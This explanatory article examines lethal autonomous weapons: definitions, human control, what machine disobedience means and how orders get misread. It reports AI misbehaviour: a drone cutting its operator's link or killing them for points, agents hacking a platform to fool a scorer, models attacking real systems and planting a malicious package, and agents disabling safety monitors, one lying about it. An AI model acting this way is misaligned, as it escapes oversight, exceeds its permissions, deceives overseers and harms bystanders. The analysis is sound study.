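# Could a lethal autonomous weapon disobey its operators, and what would it mean for it to be predictable?

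## What is a lethal autonomous system, and in what sense does it decide?

A lethal autonomous system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. The operator is the person or command that activates the system, gives it orders and may recall it. Diplomats and lawyers usually write "lethal autonomous weapon systems", or LAWS, and opponents often say "killer robots". Navies have had some of these weapons for decades, in the form of guns that can fire by themselves at incoming missiles. Others are drones that find their targets with a camera. Engineers have also begun to connect robots to the general-purpose AI models behind chatbots, but no military is publicly known to have fielded a weapon that uses one. People tend to confuse two questions about these machines: whether one could do something other than what its operator ordered,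 and how well anyone can foresee what it will do.

### The "select and engage" test

No definition of lethal autonomous weapons is universally accepted. According to *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), the most cited one comes from Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, which the department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". In military usage, to engage a target is to attack it.

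The wording has barely changed in a decade. Human Rights Watch (2023), which wants a treaty to prohibit and regulate such weapons, found that the newer version drops the word "human" before "operator" but still defines an operator as a person. A machine supervising the weapon would therefore not count as an operator.

The test depends only on who selects the target. An autonomous weapon can be simple, and it can have human supervision, since the definition expressly includes "operator-supervised" systems (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets that a human operator has selected. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, gives the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that few people call autonomous. A pilot chooses to launch it at an aircraft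 on the radar screen, often far beyond sight, and the missile then uses its own radar to find and destroy that aircraft.

The Israeli Harpy is harder to classify. It is a small flying munition that can circle for up to two and a half hours and dive on a certain type of radar when it detects one. Its operator chooses the type of target and the area, but need not know which radar the Harpy will hit, or whether it will hit any. Horowitz thinks it arguably qualifies as fully autonomous, while *The Debate About Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Has Reached a Fever Pitch* (Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts, 2021) puts it between the upper tiers of autonomy.

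The verb "select" is ambiguous. Heather Roff, a researcher who studies these weapons, asked in an interview with the Future of Life Institute whether it means anything more than "detect". If homing in on a signal is enough, then autonomous weapons have existed since the Second World War, as Horowitz points out. A single weapon can also change category when its mode changes. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* gives the example of C-RAM, a defence against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, which fits different definitions depending on its mode. So "select and engage" is a workable test, but it has borderline cases and describes a weapon in a particular mode better than a model of weapon.

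In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the 2023 text within 90 days and a review every year after that, partly to ensure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command". The deadline passed in early September, but the department does not appear to have published a new text by early December, so the 2023 wording is still the one to go by. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for only an update. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would go further and treat the software "kill chain", the linked steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. The weapon system may then be a network of sensors, programs and launchers rather than a single machine.

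### In, on and out of the loop

Writers often sort weapons by the person's role in the "loop", the repeating cycle in which a weapon senses, picks a target and fires. With a human in the loop, the weapon may search and track, but it does not attack until a person has chosen or approved the target. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody supervises the attack after activation.

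Weapons with a human on the loop and weapons with a human out of the loop both meet the "select and engage" test. In a given engagement, a supervisor's override switch helps only if the supervisor has time to use it, a working link to the weapon and enough information to notice that something is wrong.

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz (2025), whose old Pentagon office rewrote the directive, complains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Pentagon officials and foreign leaders keep citing a US rule requiring a human in the loop, although no such rule has ever existed. If a weapon takes no further human input after activation, people must exercise that judgment beforehand, in choosing when and where to switch it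 on and what to let it attack.

Under the directive, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attack, as long as they fire at objects such as missiles and not at people. The department also expects testing to show that a weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, will break off or prompt the operator for further input.

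Legal duties fall on people, whatever role a human plays in the system's operation. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, places three duties on those who plan or carry out an attack. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage they anticipate. Precaution requires them to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

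The Harpy shows why these duties are hard to hand over to a weapon. As Horowitz observes, it will destroy a radar on the roof of a school as readily as one on a military base. An enemy radar may well be a lawful target, so the munition could satisfy distinction in a narrow sense. But the Harpy does not weigh the harm to children in the school against the military value of destroying the radar, so a person has to do that before launch.

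### Fixed rules, learned recognition and plans in language

The American test leaves open how the machine arrives at a target, and here the weapons differ a great deal.

The oldest method uses fixed rules. The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends ships against missiles and aircraft at close range, one of a family that the US military and more than two dozen others use. Horowitz writes that a human operator normally identifies the threats and fires at them. When too many arrive at once, the operator can activate an automatic mode, in which the computer does the targeting and firing, and can stop it with a switch. In that mode, the computer targets objects whose radar measurements, such as speed and course, meet criteria that people set in advance. Militaries have fielded guns of this family for decades with little public opposition, perhaps because they mostly shoot at missiles over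 open water.

Learned recognition replaces the written criteria with a neural network, a program adjusted automatically on thousands of example images until it labels them correctly. The network gives each patch of the camera picture a score for "tank", and the drone steers to keep the highest-scoring patch in the centre of its view. As Horowitz notes in War on the Rocks, the war in Ukraine has made this method valuable because jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot.

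Forces in Ukraine have fielded camera-homing drones, but many of them are semi-autonomous under the American definition because the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen and the software only takes over the last stretch of the flight. There is less evidence of drones that also pick the vehicle. The Ukrainian firm Saker told *New Scientist* in 2023 that its Scout drone could recognise 64 types of Russian military equipment and had carried out some attacks without an operator, on a small scale, though this rests on the company's word. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, reported on a congressional watchdog's survey of current Pentagon projects, which included weapons for recognising targets and defeating camouflage. Officials acknowledged that such projects do not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines.

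The newest method is a goal-directed agent that plans in language. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions it picks itself. This kind is built around a large language model, an AI model trained on text, and often images, that can answer questions, write code and direct tools or robots. The agent receives an instruction in ordinary words, along with camera images or other readings. It writes a plan, issues a command, receives the result and revises the plan, repeating these steps until it judges the task finished. Unlike a fixed-rule gun, which has one narrow task, an agent can take an order that its designers never anticipated, and it has to work out the steps for itself.

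The evidence for this method comes from demonstrations without weapons, and the results depend heavily on how the model connects to the robot. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller, a separate program already trained to make the robot walk or grasp. Without such a controller, the leading models tested could not control a humanoid robot, though the newer models were substantially better at turning sensor input into suitable actions.

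In another Anthropic experiment, the language model Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the software to operate a real robot dog. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction, approved the model's commands and told it when to start the next task. The model was at least ten times faster on every task that at least one human team had completed in an earlier trial.

If a military built a weapon around such an agent, it would probably combine all three methods. The language model would plan, a recognition network would find objects in the picture, and fixed rules might forbid firing outside a certain area. An order would pass through each layer, and each layer could fail in its own way. There is no public evidence that any military has fielded a weapon in which a language agent chooses and attacks targets by itself. The behaviour of chatbots and software agents is therefore evidence about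 a possible future weapon, and only indirectly about the ones in service.

American forces are reorganising to use far more uncrewed equipment. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring together the military's scattered drone efforts. It is due to begin operating on 1 October 2027, according to a memo of 30 November reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but officials wrote in the memo that the secretary could delegate existing powers if no law is passed in time. Although the command's name refers only to autonomous warfare, its mission statement covers cheap "unmanned capabilities", which include drones that a pilot flies by remote control as well as weapons that pick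 their own targets.

### What "decides" means

Engineers use "decide" in a minimal sense. A system decides when it follows some procedure to choose among possible actions based on its inputs. Official definitions of AI follow this usage. For example, a Department of Defense definition quoted by Hepworth and colleagues describes machines that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments".

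The procedure a system uses to choose its actions, which engineers call a policy, can be written as a function a = π(h). Here h is the history, meaning everything the sensors and the operator have supplied so far, and a is an action such as "fire", "wait" or "turn left". In the Phalanx, π is a set of comparisons with preset criteria. In a camera drone that picks its own targets, π might be "attack if the network's score for 'tank' is at least t", where t is a threshold that a person chose. With a lower t, the drone misses fewer tanks but attacks more tractors by mistake. A language agent generates pages of text to choose an action, usually with some randomness, so the same h can lead to different actions. The function then gives a probability for each action, π(a | h), instead of a single action.

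By this standard a thermostat decides too, but people can apply this thin sense of "decide" without first settling what a mind is. The physicist Gubrud (2015), who is otherwise critical of the directive, found its definition helpful because it sets aside arguments about free will and moral autonomy. A weapon can be autonomous in the directive's sense without having a will of its own.

In 2011 the British Ministry of Defence used a much stricter definition, which reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher level intent and direction". Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* criticised this as a demand for something close to self-awareness. The definition would exclude the Phalanx, the Harpy and every camera drone now flying. It seems less far-fetched now than it did in 2011, because language agents can turn a broadly worded instruction into steps. Their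 success at this does not settle whether they understand the instruction or want anything. An agent could carry out a commander's intent perfectly without understanding it, and could depart from that intent without wanting to.

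## What would count as disobedience by a machine?

Suppose an armed drone is circling a road and dropping small bombs on military vehicles. Its operator has activated it for forty minutes, during which it needs no further approval to attack. After ten minutes the operator sees buses full of civilians joining the column and sends an order to abort. The drone bombs two more vehicles. At least five different causes could produce this behaviour. A witness might well call it disobedience in every case, but some of the causes look much more like disobedience than others.

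### Five causes of the same attack

The order may never have arrived, perhaps because the enemy was jamming the radio link. The drone's policy π(a | h) depends on the history h, which then contains no abort order, so the drone carries on as if the operator had sent none. Investigators would test for this by sending the same order over a working link and seeing whether the drone stops. No engineer can rule out jamming, so it matters what a weapon does when it receives no orders. In 2012 the Department of Defense barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting new targets after losing communications. Scharre (2023) reads the newer directive as ruling out any autonomous weapon without limits in time and geography. A time limit of forty minutes would end the attack even if no message got through.

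The software may instead have misread the order. The operator meant "abort" to end the mission, but the software interpreted it as canceling only the current bombing run, so the drone broke off that run and began another. Repeating "abort" would not help, so if it fails and "stop all attacks and fly home" works, the cause is probably a misreading.

The software may also have registered the order correctly but ranked it below the assigned goal. Suppose the planner values a destroyed vehicle at 10, estimates a 0.6 chance of a hit, and subtracts 4 for acting against an abort order. Another attack scores 0.6 × 10 − 4 = 2 and stopping scores 0, so the drone attacks. If testers cut the vehicle's value to 5, the attack scores −1 and the drone stops. Wording the order more clearly would not change these scores. A language agent may have no such number to adjust, so testers would have to tone down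 the mission instructions and see whether the agent then obeys the abort order.

*Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a domestic example of an outweighed order. A man who has already had two beers asks his robot for another, but its battery is low, so it goes to the charging station instead, and he may be too drunk to notice. The paper classes this as a kind of disobedience that depends on a low chance of detection. This suggests a further test of whether the machine behaves differently when its inputs indicate that someone is watching.

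A built-in rule could also prevent the drone from obeying an order. An enemy could send fake abort orders, so designers might make the drone reject any abort order that lacks the current authentication code. If the code changed at midnight and the operator used the old one, the drone would follow the rule as designed and keep bombing. Investigators could test whether the rule caused the refusal by deleting it in a simulation and sending the same order again.

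Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *R-HTN*, ran a comparison much like this with simulated, unarmed drones. A user sends the drones to destinations on a grid that contains "red zones". Each rule is a function that returns "true" when a drone is in a zone it must avoid. "Compliant" drones plan without the rules. "Nonadaptive" drones stop when they detect a violation and wait for a new command. "Adaptive" drones look for another route, and if the next step would enter a red zone, they take the permitted step that leaves them closest to their goal. The drones with rules never violated them, and they pursued the user's goals where they could, though not always as the user expected.

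Finally, the refusal could come from a trained value rather than a written rule. Suppose developers trained a drone's language model on thousands of examples in which protecting friendly soldiers came first. The drone's bombing is now keeping enemy vehicles away from a trapped patrol, and the model declines to abort. Testers cannot delete a line of code, but they can tell the model that the patrol has reached safety, or try a copy trained on different examples. They can also withdraw the mission. If the drone was attacking only to achieve its assigned goal, it should then stop, but if it was acting on the trained value, it should keep defending the patrol.

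To run any of these tests, investigators would need a record of the drone's inputs and a copy of its software. Because a language agent's choices usually involve some randomness, they would also have to run each version of a test many times and compare how often the drone stops. The causes can also combine, as when a jammed link delivers only half an order and the software misreads that half.

The machine's own explanation of why it continued is weaker evidence. Slavkovik and colleagues would let an agent offer a justification, but would accept it only if it is relevant, fits the record and does not conflict with reliable evidence. *AI Rebel Agents* (Coman and Aha, 2018) discusses agents that could produce stories to justify their rebellion "either sincerely or deceptively". Even without deception, a language agent's fluent explanation might have little to do with what caused the attack.

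### The case for calling it malfunction

The glossary in the Department of Defense's directive has no entry for disobedience. It defines "unintended engagement" as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, which covers the bombing after the abort order whatever the cause. It also defines "failure" broadly, to include any inability to perform "as intended or designed", which can result from jamming, coding errors, human error or unanticipated situations. That term fits the dead radio well but fits the authentication rule awkwardly, because the rule worked as designed.

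The United States Code's *Willfully disobeying superior commissioned officer* (2024) makes it a crime for anyone subject to military law to wilfully disobey a superior officer's lawful command. The accused must have known about the order, and forgetting it is not enough. A soldier who missed an order because a radio failed, or who honestly misunderstood it, has not disobeyed in this sense. Slavkovik and colleagues draw a similar line for machines by defining disobedience as the intentional violation of a norm. It remains disputed whether a machine disobeys when it does not carry out an order because other considerations outweigh it, because a built-in rule forbids it, or because it conflicts with a value the machine acquired in training.

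On a strict view, even these are malfunctions, because a machine that disobeyed would have to understand what an order is, have its own reason for defying it, and have moral autonomy, the capacity to govern its conduct by principles it accepts, and no machine meets these conditions. Ganascia, Tessier and Powers (2018), in *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"*, support part of this view, although they write about killing rather than orders. They object to the phrase "killer robot" because it suggests a machine that intends to kill and is conscious of that intention. They argue that at the current stage of science it makes no sense to attribute intention or consciousness of it to a machine, and that nobody calls a missile a "killer missile" when it kills someone. By autonomy they mean only that a machine can function independently of others, with non-trivial behaviour, in complex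 and unpredictable surroundings.

Their point that recognition software cannot assess the situation around a target still seems right for the simpler weapons in service. Their doubts about machine understanding are less convincing now. They thought a weapon able to recognise complex targets would need a formal mathematical description of the possible states of its environment, but language agents now work from pictures and ordinary sentences without one. This suggests that the strict view wrongly treats several things as inseparable, since a system might use the content of an order competently without having any conscious intention or being a fit object of blame.

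Conroy (2024), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, gave a different reason for scepticism on a panel at a Red Cross conference, arguing that humans design, develop, deploy and control every "machine mind", so these weapons are "extensions of human will". People did design and deploy the drone whose radio failed, but nobody controlled it for the last thirty minutes. Developers who train a value into a model choose the examples but don't write the model's response to each future order, and the response may surprise them. Conroy's argument is stronger on legal responsibility, which stays with people.

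### Rebel agents and the intentional stance

The rival view requires much less. It holds that a machine disobeys if it represents an order and acts against it to pursue a goal that it also represents. A machine represents an order, in this sense, if it has an internal state that carries the order's content and can affect what the machine does. The idea owes much to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who used the term "intentional stance" for treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs, desires and goals. People take this stance toward a chess program when they expect it to protect its queen, and the prediction is usually right whether or not the program experiences wanting to win.

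At the US Naval Research Laboratory, David Aha and Alexandra Coman developed a framework for machines that can disobey. *The AI Rebellion* (Aha and Coman, 2017) defines a rebel agent as one that can object to or reject the goals and plans that others assign to it, or challenge their behaviour. They use "rebellion" for anything from reluctance to outright refusal, and they think it is often useful, for instance when a task is unsafe. They call the person or machine that the agent opposes the "interactor".

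They sort rebellions by three features. A rebellion can be explicit, like an open objection, or implicit, like stating an opinion that differs from everyone else's. It can concern the agent's own behaviour or the interactor's. It can also be reactive, meaning that it responds to a request, or start with the agent. If the drone over the road answered the abort order with a message that it would continue, that would be an explicit, reactive rebellion about its own behaviour.

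A full episode of rebellion has four stages. First, the agent monitors changes that affect its motivation to rebel. It then weighs whether to rebel, expresses its objection or refusal, and responds to the interactor's reaction by insisting or giving way. Aha and Coman separate the motive for rebelling, such as safety, from supporting factors, such as the chance of success. They think most rebellions start because the agent and the interactor have different information.

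*The Ideal Rebellion* (Boggs, Dannenhauer and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated drone that sprays herbicide on invasive plants at locations an operator picks. If the drone detects an endangered plant within range of the spray, it objects, explains why, and suggests other targets if it can find any. The operator can insist, but the drone makes the final decision, which is a weighted random choice between complying and refusing. If it refuses, it automatically rejects that goal from then on.

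Only part of the drone's behaviour looks like acting for a reason. It objects because of the endangered plant, and would spray if the plant weren't there. But when the operator insists, a random number determines what the drone does next. It would be hard to call a refusal at that point principled, even though it would look that way from the outside.

The rival view may count too many things as disobedience. Aha and Coman suggest, as one possible trigger, a line of code that starts a rebellion when a number called "discontent" exceeds 5. A central heating system that keeps running to prevent frost after someone turns it off might also qualify. According to Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics*, the 2018 version of the framework also covers unintentional disobedience and misunderstood commands. That breadth may suit designers, but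 it blurs the difference between misunderstanding an order and refusing it. Mirsky and Stone prefer a narrower idea modelled on guide dogs, in which a robot overrides its handler's command in order to serve the handler's own objectives.

Defenders of the intentional stance can reply that describing a machine in terms of goals becomes more useful the more flexibly its behaviour responds to the content of an order. If the drone received the abort order and rushed its remaining attacks before the operator could cut the power, it would be responding to the order's content in a way that no heating system could.

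Some legal writers take this approach. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) treats the intentional stance as a practical necessity and separates attributing intentions to a system from deciding its status. *The Legal Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Nay, 2026) argues that legal intent "does not require an analysis of inner mental states", so the law could give weight to an AI system's intentions without calling it conscious or a person. Nay runs a company that sells such infrastructure, and so has an interest in this conclusion. A convention for allocating blame and risk also cannot show that anything inside the machine resembles a soldier's will.

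### What depends on the word

Whatever the cause, the attack continued after the operator withdrew permission, so the immediate effect is the same for the people on the road and for the commander. The cause matters because the commander has to prevent another such attack, and different causes require very different remedies.

If an order was lost, the drone needs a better link or a shorter time limit. If it was misread, operators need plainer commands that the drone repeats back. If the goal outweighed the order, engineers should stop letting the drone weigh an abort against the value of the target. A bad rule needs an exception or a rewrite. A trained value is probably the hardest to fix, because retraining can disturb other behaviour and every copy of the model may share the problem.

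"Malfunction" is therefore a poor label for all five, because it could lead engineers to look for a broken part that may not exist. "Disobedience" can also mislead, because it suggests defiance when the cause may only be a dead radio, and it can draw attention away from whoever set the weights or wrote the rule. It can also suggest that the machine had information its operator lacked. The herbicide drone did, since it could see the endangered plant, but in the case of the abort order the operator saw the buses. Whether anyone should design a weapon to refuse orders is a separate question.

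### Which kinds of choice apply to present machines

In the weakest sense, a machine chooses to disobey when it receives an order and its policy selects an action that conflicts with the order. Even a simple weapon with an authentication rule could do that.

In a more demanding sense, a machine disobeys only if both the order and a competing goal shape its action, so that changing either can change what it does. The simulated drones that avoid red zones come close to this standard because programmers wrote their rules and goals explicitly. A language agent could also meet it, and the tests for an outweighed order or a trained value would help show whether it had. There is no public evidence that a fielded weapon has disobeyed in this sense, and the recognition network in a camera drone has no order that could compete with another goal.

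"Reasons of its own" is harder to define. If the phrase means a stable disposition that the operator did not supply, repeated tests could reveal one in a trained model. Developers put it there, but people also get many of their values from parents and teachers, so an outside origin does not by itself show that the disposition isn't the machine's own. If the phrase means that the reasons matter to the machine, or that it feels something when it defies an order, the claim is about consciousness. Moral autonomy may raise the same problem, but philosophers disagree about whether it requires consciousness.

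The five tests cannot settle that question. Two drones with the same policy π(a | h) would behave identically whenever an instruction was repeated, reworded or deleted, even if only one of them were conscious. Examining their internal workings would not settle it either without an agreed theory of which workings produce consciousness. Investigators could establish that the abort order arrived, that the software registered it correctly and that a trained value outweighed it, and still be unable to tell whether the drone had defied anyone in the way a soldier can.

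## How could a machine follow an order in a way nobody intended?

A machine may do something its operator would have forbidden even when every part works and every message arrives. People cannot give a machine their wishes directly, so they give it a score to maximise, examples to learn from or an instruction in words, and any of these can leave out something that matters. The result is often reinterpretation, in which the machine acts on a reading of the order that the operator did not intend.

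### A score that leaves something out

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions, often in a simulator, and a program awards points for the results. The training software then adjusts the agent to do more of whatever earned points. The points stand in for what the developers want. If the developers forget to score something they care about, the training doesn't teach the agent to protect it.

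The best-known military example is fictional. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a simulated drone assigned to destroy surface-to-air missile sites. A human operator had the final say on each strike. According to Hamilton's account, quoted in The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*, the drone earned points for destroying sites, so it killed the operator who kept forbidding strikes. When the trainers took points away for that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

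Hamilton later told the conference's host, the Royal Aeronautical Society, that he "mis-spoke" and had described a thought experiment from outside the military. He and an Air Force spokesperson said the service had never run such a simulation. Hamilton added that the service would not need to run one "in order to realize that this is a plausible outcome". The story is therefore not evidence about any real drone, but we can check with simple arithmetic whether the incentive in it makes sense.

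Suppose a drone earns 10 points for each missile site it destroys, and the operator forbids strikes on three of ten sites. If the drone obeys, it destroys seven sites and earns 70 points. But if it is allowed to fire unless it receives a refusal, it can cut the link before the operator answers, destroy all ten sites and earn 100. Cutting the link gains it 30 points, 10 for each refusal it blocks, so the more often an operator refuses, the more the drone gains by cutting the link.

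Killing the operator would also earn 100. If the trainers subtract 50 points for harming the operator, that plan earns only 50, which is less than the drone would earn by obeying. Any penalty above 30 would have this effect. But destroying the tower still earns 100, because it carries no penalty. If the trainers penalise that too, the drone could fly behind a hill where the signal doesn't reach.

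Changing what earns points works better. If only approved strikes count, a drone that cuts the link at the start receives no approvals and earns no points.

| What the drone does | 10 points per site destroyed | The same, minus 50 for harming the operator | 10 points per approved strike only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Kills the operator, then destroys all ten sites | 100 | 50 | 0 |
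| Destroys the tower, then all ten sites | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Under the last scheme, protecting the tower even helps the drone's score, since it earns points only from approvals. But extra approvals would still raise that score. If the operator decides by looking at the drone's own pictures, a drone that framed them to leave out the houses next to the three forbidden sites might get ten approvals and earn 100. If the program counts thirty seconds of silence as approval, the drone could again gain points by cutting the link. The score also still omits whatever else the trainers forgot, so the drone would lose no points if a bystander died in an approved strike.

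The War Zone raised a more basic objection. It asked why designers would only subtract points for attacking friendly forces when they could make such an attack impossible, for example by fencing off areas in the software. It also asked how a drone that needed human input before each strike could have fired without it, unless it could rewrite its own settings. These are fair questions. A lock that opens only on a valid approval would stop the drone from firing without one, even if it still had an incentive to do so.

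The drone would also have had to discover the trick. Reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour the agent has already tried. The simulator would need to contain a tower the drone could hit and a radio link that failed when the tower fell, and the drone would have to hit the tower at least once by chance. Hamilton was right that the incentive exists, but a drone trained this way might never discover the trick. An agent built on a language model would not need to hit the tower by chance first, because it could work out from general knowledge what a communications tower is for.

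In July 2026, software agents at OpenAI pursued a score in a way their developers had forbidden. During a cybersecurity test, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the records on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that roughly 1,200 agents were exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

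The investigators concluded that the agents' main motive was to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, and that stealing answer keys mattered less. Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the permitted way. The test designers estimated that this was true of 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs. An agent with an impossible task gets no credit for honest work, which makes any other way of passing more attractive.

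These agents understood their instructions, and their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. Some of them also ran experiments that could ruin their own chances in order to gather information for the others, so they were not only maximising their own points. Agents recruiting for these experiments often looked for others with little budget left, which had less to lose, but this does not explain every case. One researcher noted that the agents' training had included some collaboration with other agents, which could explain why they took on one another's requests.

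Whenever the agents gave a reason for altering their transcripts, it was to trick the automated scorer. The records did not show them tampering with evidence to deceive people. But Wijk and colleagues had only six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents, including one of the models involved in the attack, to read the material. Their remit did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances.

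### A goal learned from a coincidence

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when the scoring is correct. Suppose developers adopt the better scheme, with 10 points for each approved strike and a penalty for each forbidden one. In their simulator, the operator happens to approve strikes on the seven missile sites in open country and forbid strikes on the three beside buildings. A drone could earn 70 points by learning to attack what the operator approves, or by learning to attack sites in open country and ignore the radio, so the developers can't tell from the score which goal it has learned.

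Later, in combat, the operator forbids an attack on a site in open country because friendly troops captured it that morning. The drone that learned the wrong goal attacks it anyway. AI researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The drone finds and hits targets as skilfully as before, but the goal it learned matched the intended one only under training conditions. More runs of the same kind would not reveal the problem. The developers would need runs in which the operator forbids a site in open country, and they would have to notice the coincidence before they could create them.

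Something like this may have contributed to four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, though the evidence is incomplete. Anthropic's Claude models were doing cybersecurity exercises and had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. An error in the set-up had left the connection open, and the models got into real organisations' systems.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package into a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear signs that it was not. When Anthropic showed the same outputs one at a time to separate copies of the model, without the preceding context, the copies were much more likely to judge that the outputs came from a real system. Anthropic also re-ran the model from points in the record with the evidence altered. Stronger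 hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but made little difference to its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real, and concluded that it was a full replica. It later recognised its mistake and stopped its attack at once. That may have been luck, because it continued the attack in most of the re-runs.

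In July, Anthropic said the models seemed to attack because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, it withdrew that explanation because it had relied too much on what the models wrote. It now describes biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify continuing, and recklessness in pursuing the task. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned exercise, coordinated with each other or tried to conceal what they had done.

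Training may explain this. Many of the environments in which these models learn are simulations, so Anthropic suspects that they may tend to assume they are in one when they are unsure. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by reasoning that the setting was simulated. It was right about the setting, so the acts did no outside damage, much as ignoring the radio did none in the drone's simulator. However, Anthropic found no single root cause, and biased reasoning did not become more common as training went on, which is evidence against the idea that training directly rewarded it.

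The mix of training tasks seems to matter. Anthropic took a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 and gave it more practice at respecting limits, including impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. This copy averaged about 2.8 on a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

Newer models also did better in a simulated replication of the worst incident. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are hard to interpret, partly because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models were also correct this time when they concluded that nothing was real.

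### The gaps in every order

No commander can write down everything an order implies. "Hold the bridge until dark" doesn't specify whether a lieutenant should fire on a fishing boat, or what to do if friendly engineers arrive to blow the bridge up. The lieutenant fills such gaps using training, the law and a sense of what the commander is trying to achieve, and can radio back if still in doubt. This is why armies often state the purpose of an operation along with the task.

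An agent that takes orders in words has to fill the same gaps, but may fill them differently. None of the instructions in Anthropic's four incidents specified which systems the exercise covered. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable over the network and had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A clearer order would probably have helped, at least for Opus 4.7.

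The model could also have asked for clarification, but developers sometimes discourage questions. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, penalizing one for unnecessary requests for clarification. It released that version, which its staff found much more usable. Few people want an assistant that questions every instruction, but in a weapon, asking unnecessarily would often be less harmful than guessing wrong.

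In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) describes one in which a researcher asked an agent to gather employee feedback from Slack, a workplace chat program, but to post nothing there while searching. When the monitoring system stalled, the agent first concluded that the ban on posting didn't cover automatic safety alerts. A subagent, a helper the agent had given part of the work, agreed and warned against silencing the alerts. The agent then reversed its decision and ordered the subagent to suppress them.

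In the other case, an agent was explicitly told never to disable the monitor. It was copying software from a reference version, and when it passed the job to a subagent, it asked only for monitoring "as appropriate" to that version. Both agents then treated this as permission to remove the monitor. Military orders can lose precision in the same way when they pass down a chain of command. Headquarters might forbid all fire within 200 metres of a hospital, and a planning agent might then tell the drones to avoid the hospital where practical.

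Ambiguity does not fully explain either case. The first agent had already interpreted its order sensibly before it abandoned that interpretation. The second falsely told its user that it had not removed the monitor, which no gap in the original order explains. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI thinks the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, but it has no satisfying explanation and has not ruled out a specific tendency to evade monitoring. To find out, it plans to compare how agents behave in paired scenarios and to re-run them from the same point, much as investigators might replay an abort order to a drone.

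Orders can also conflict. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model whose user told it to post its results only to Slack. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to submit results to the code-sharing site GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and got round a restriction to do so. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them specifically to remember improved their behaviour. A weapon would face the same problem whenever a new mission order clashed with a standing restriction it had received hours earlier.

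### How far this carries over to weapons

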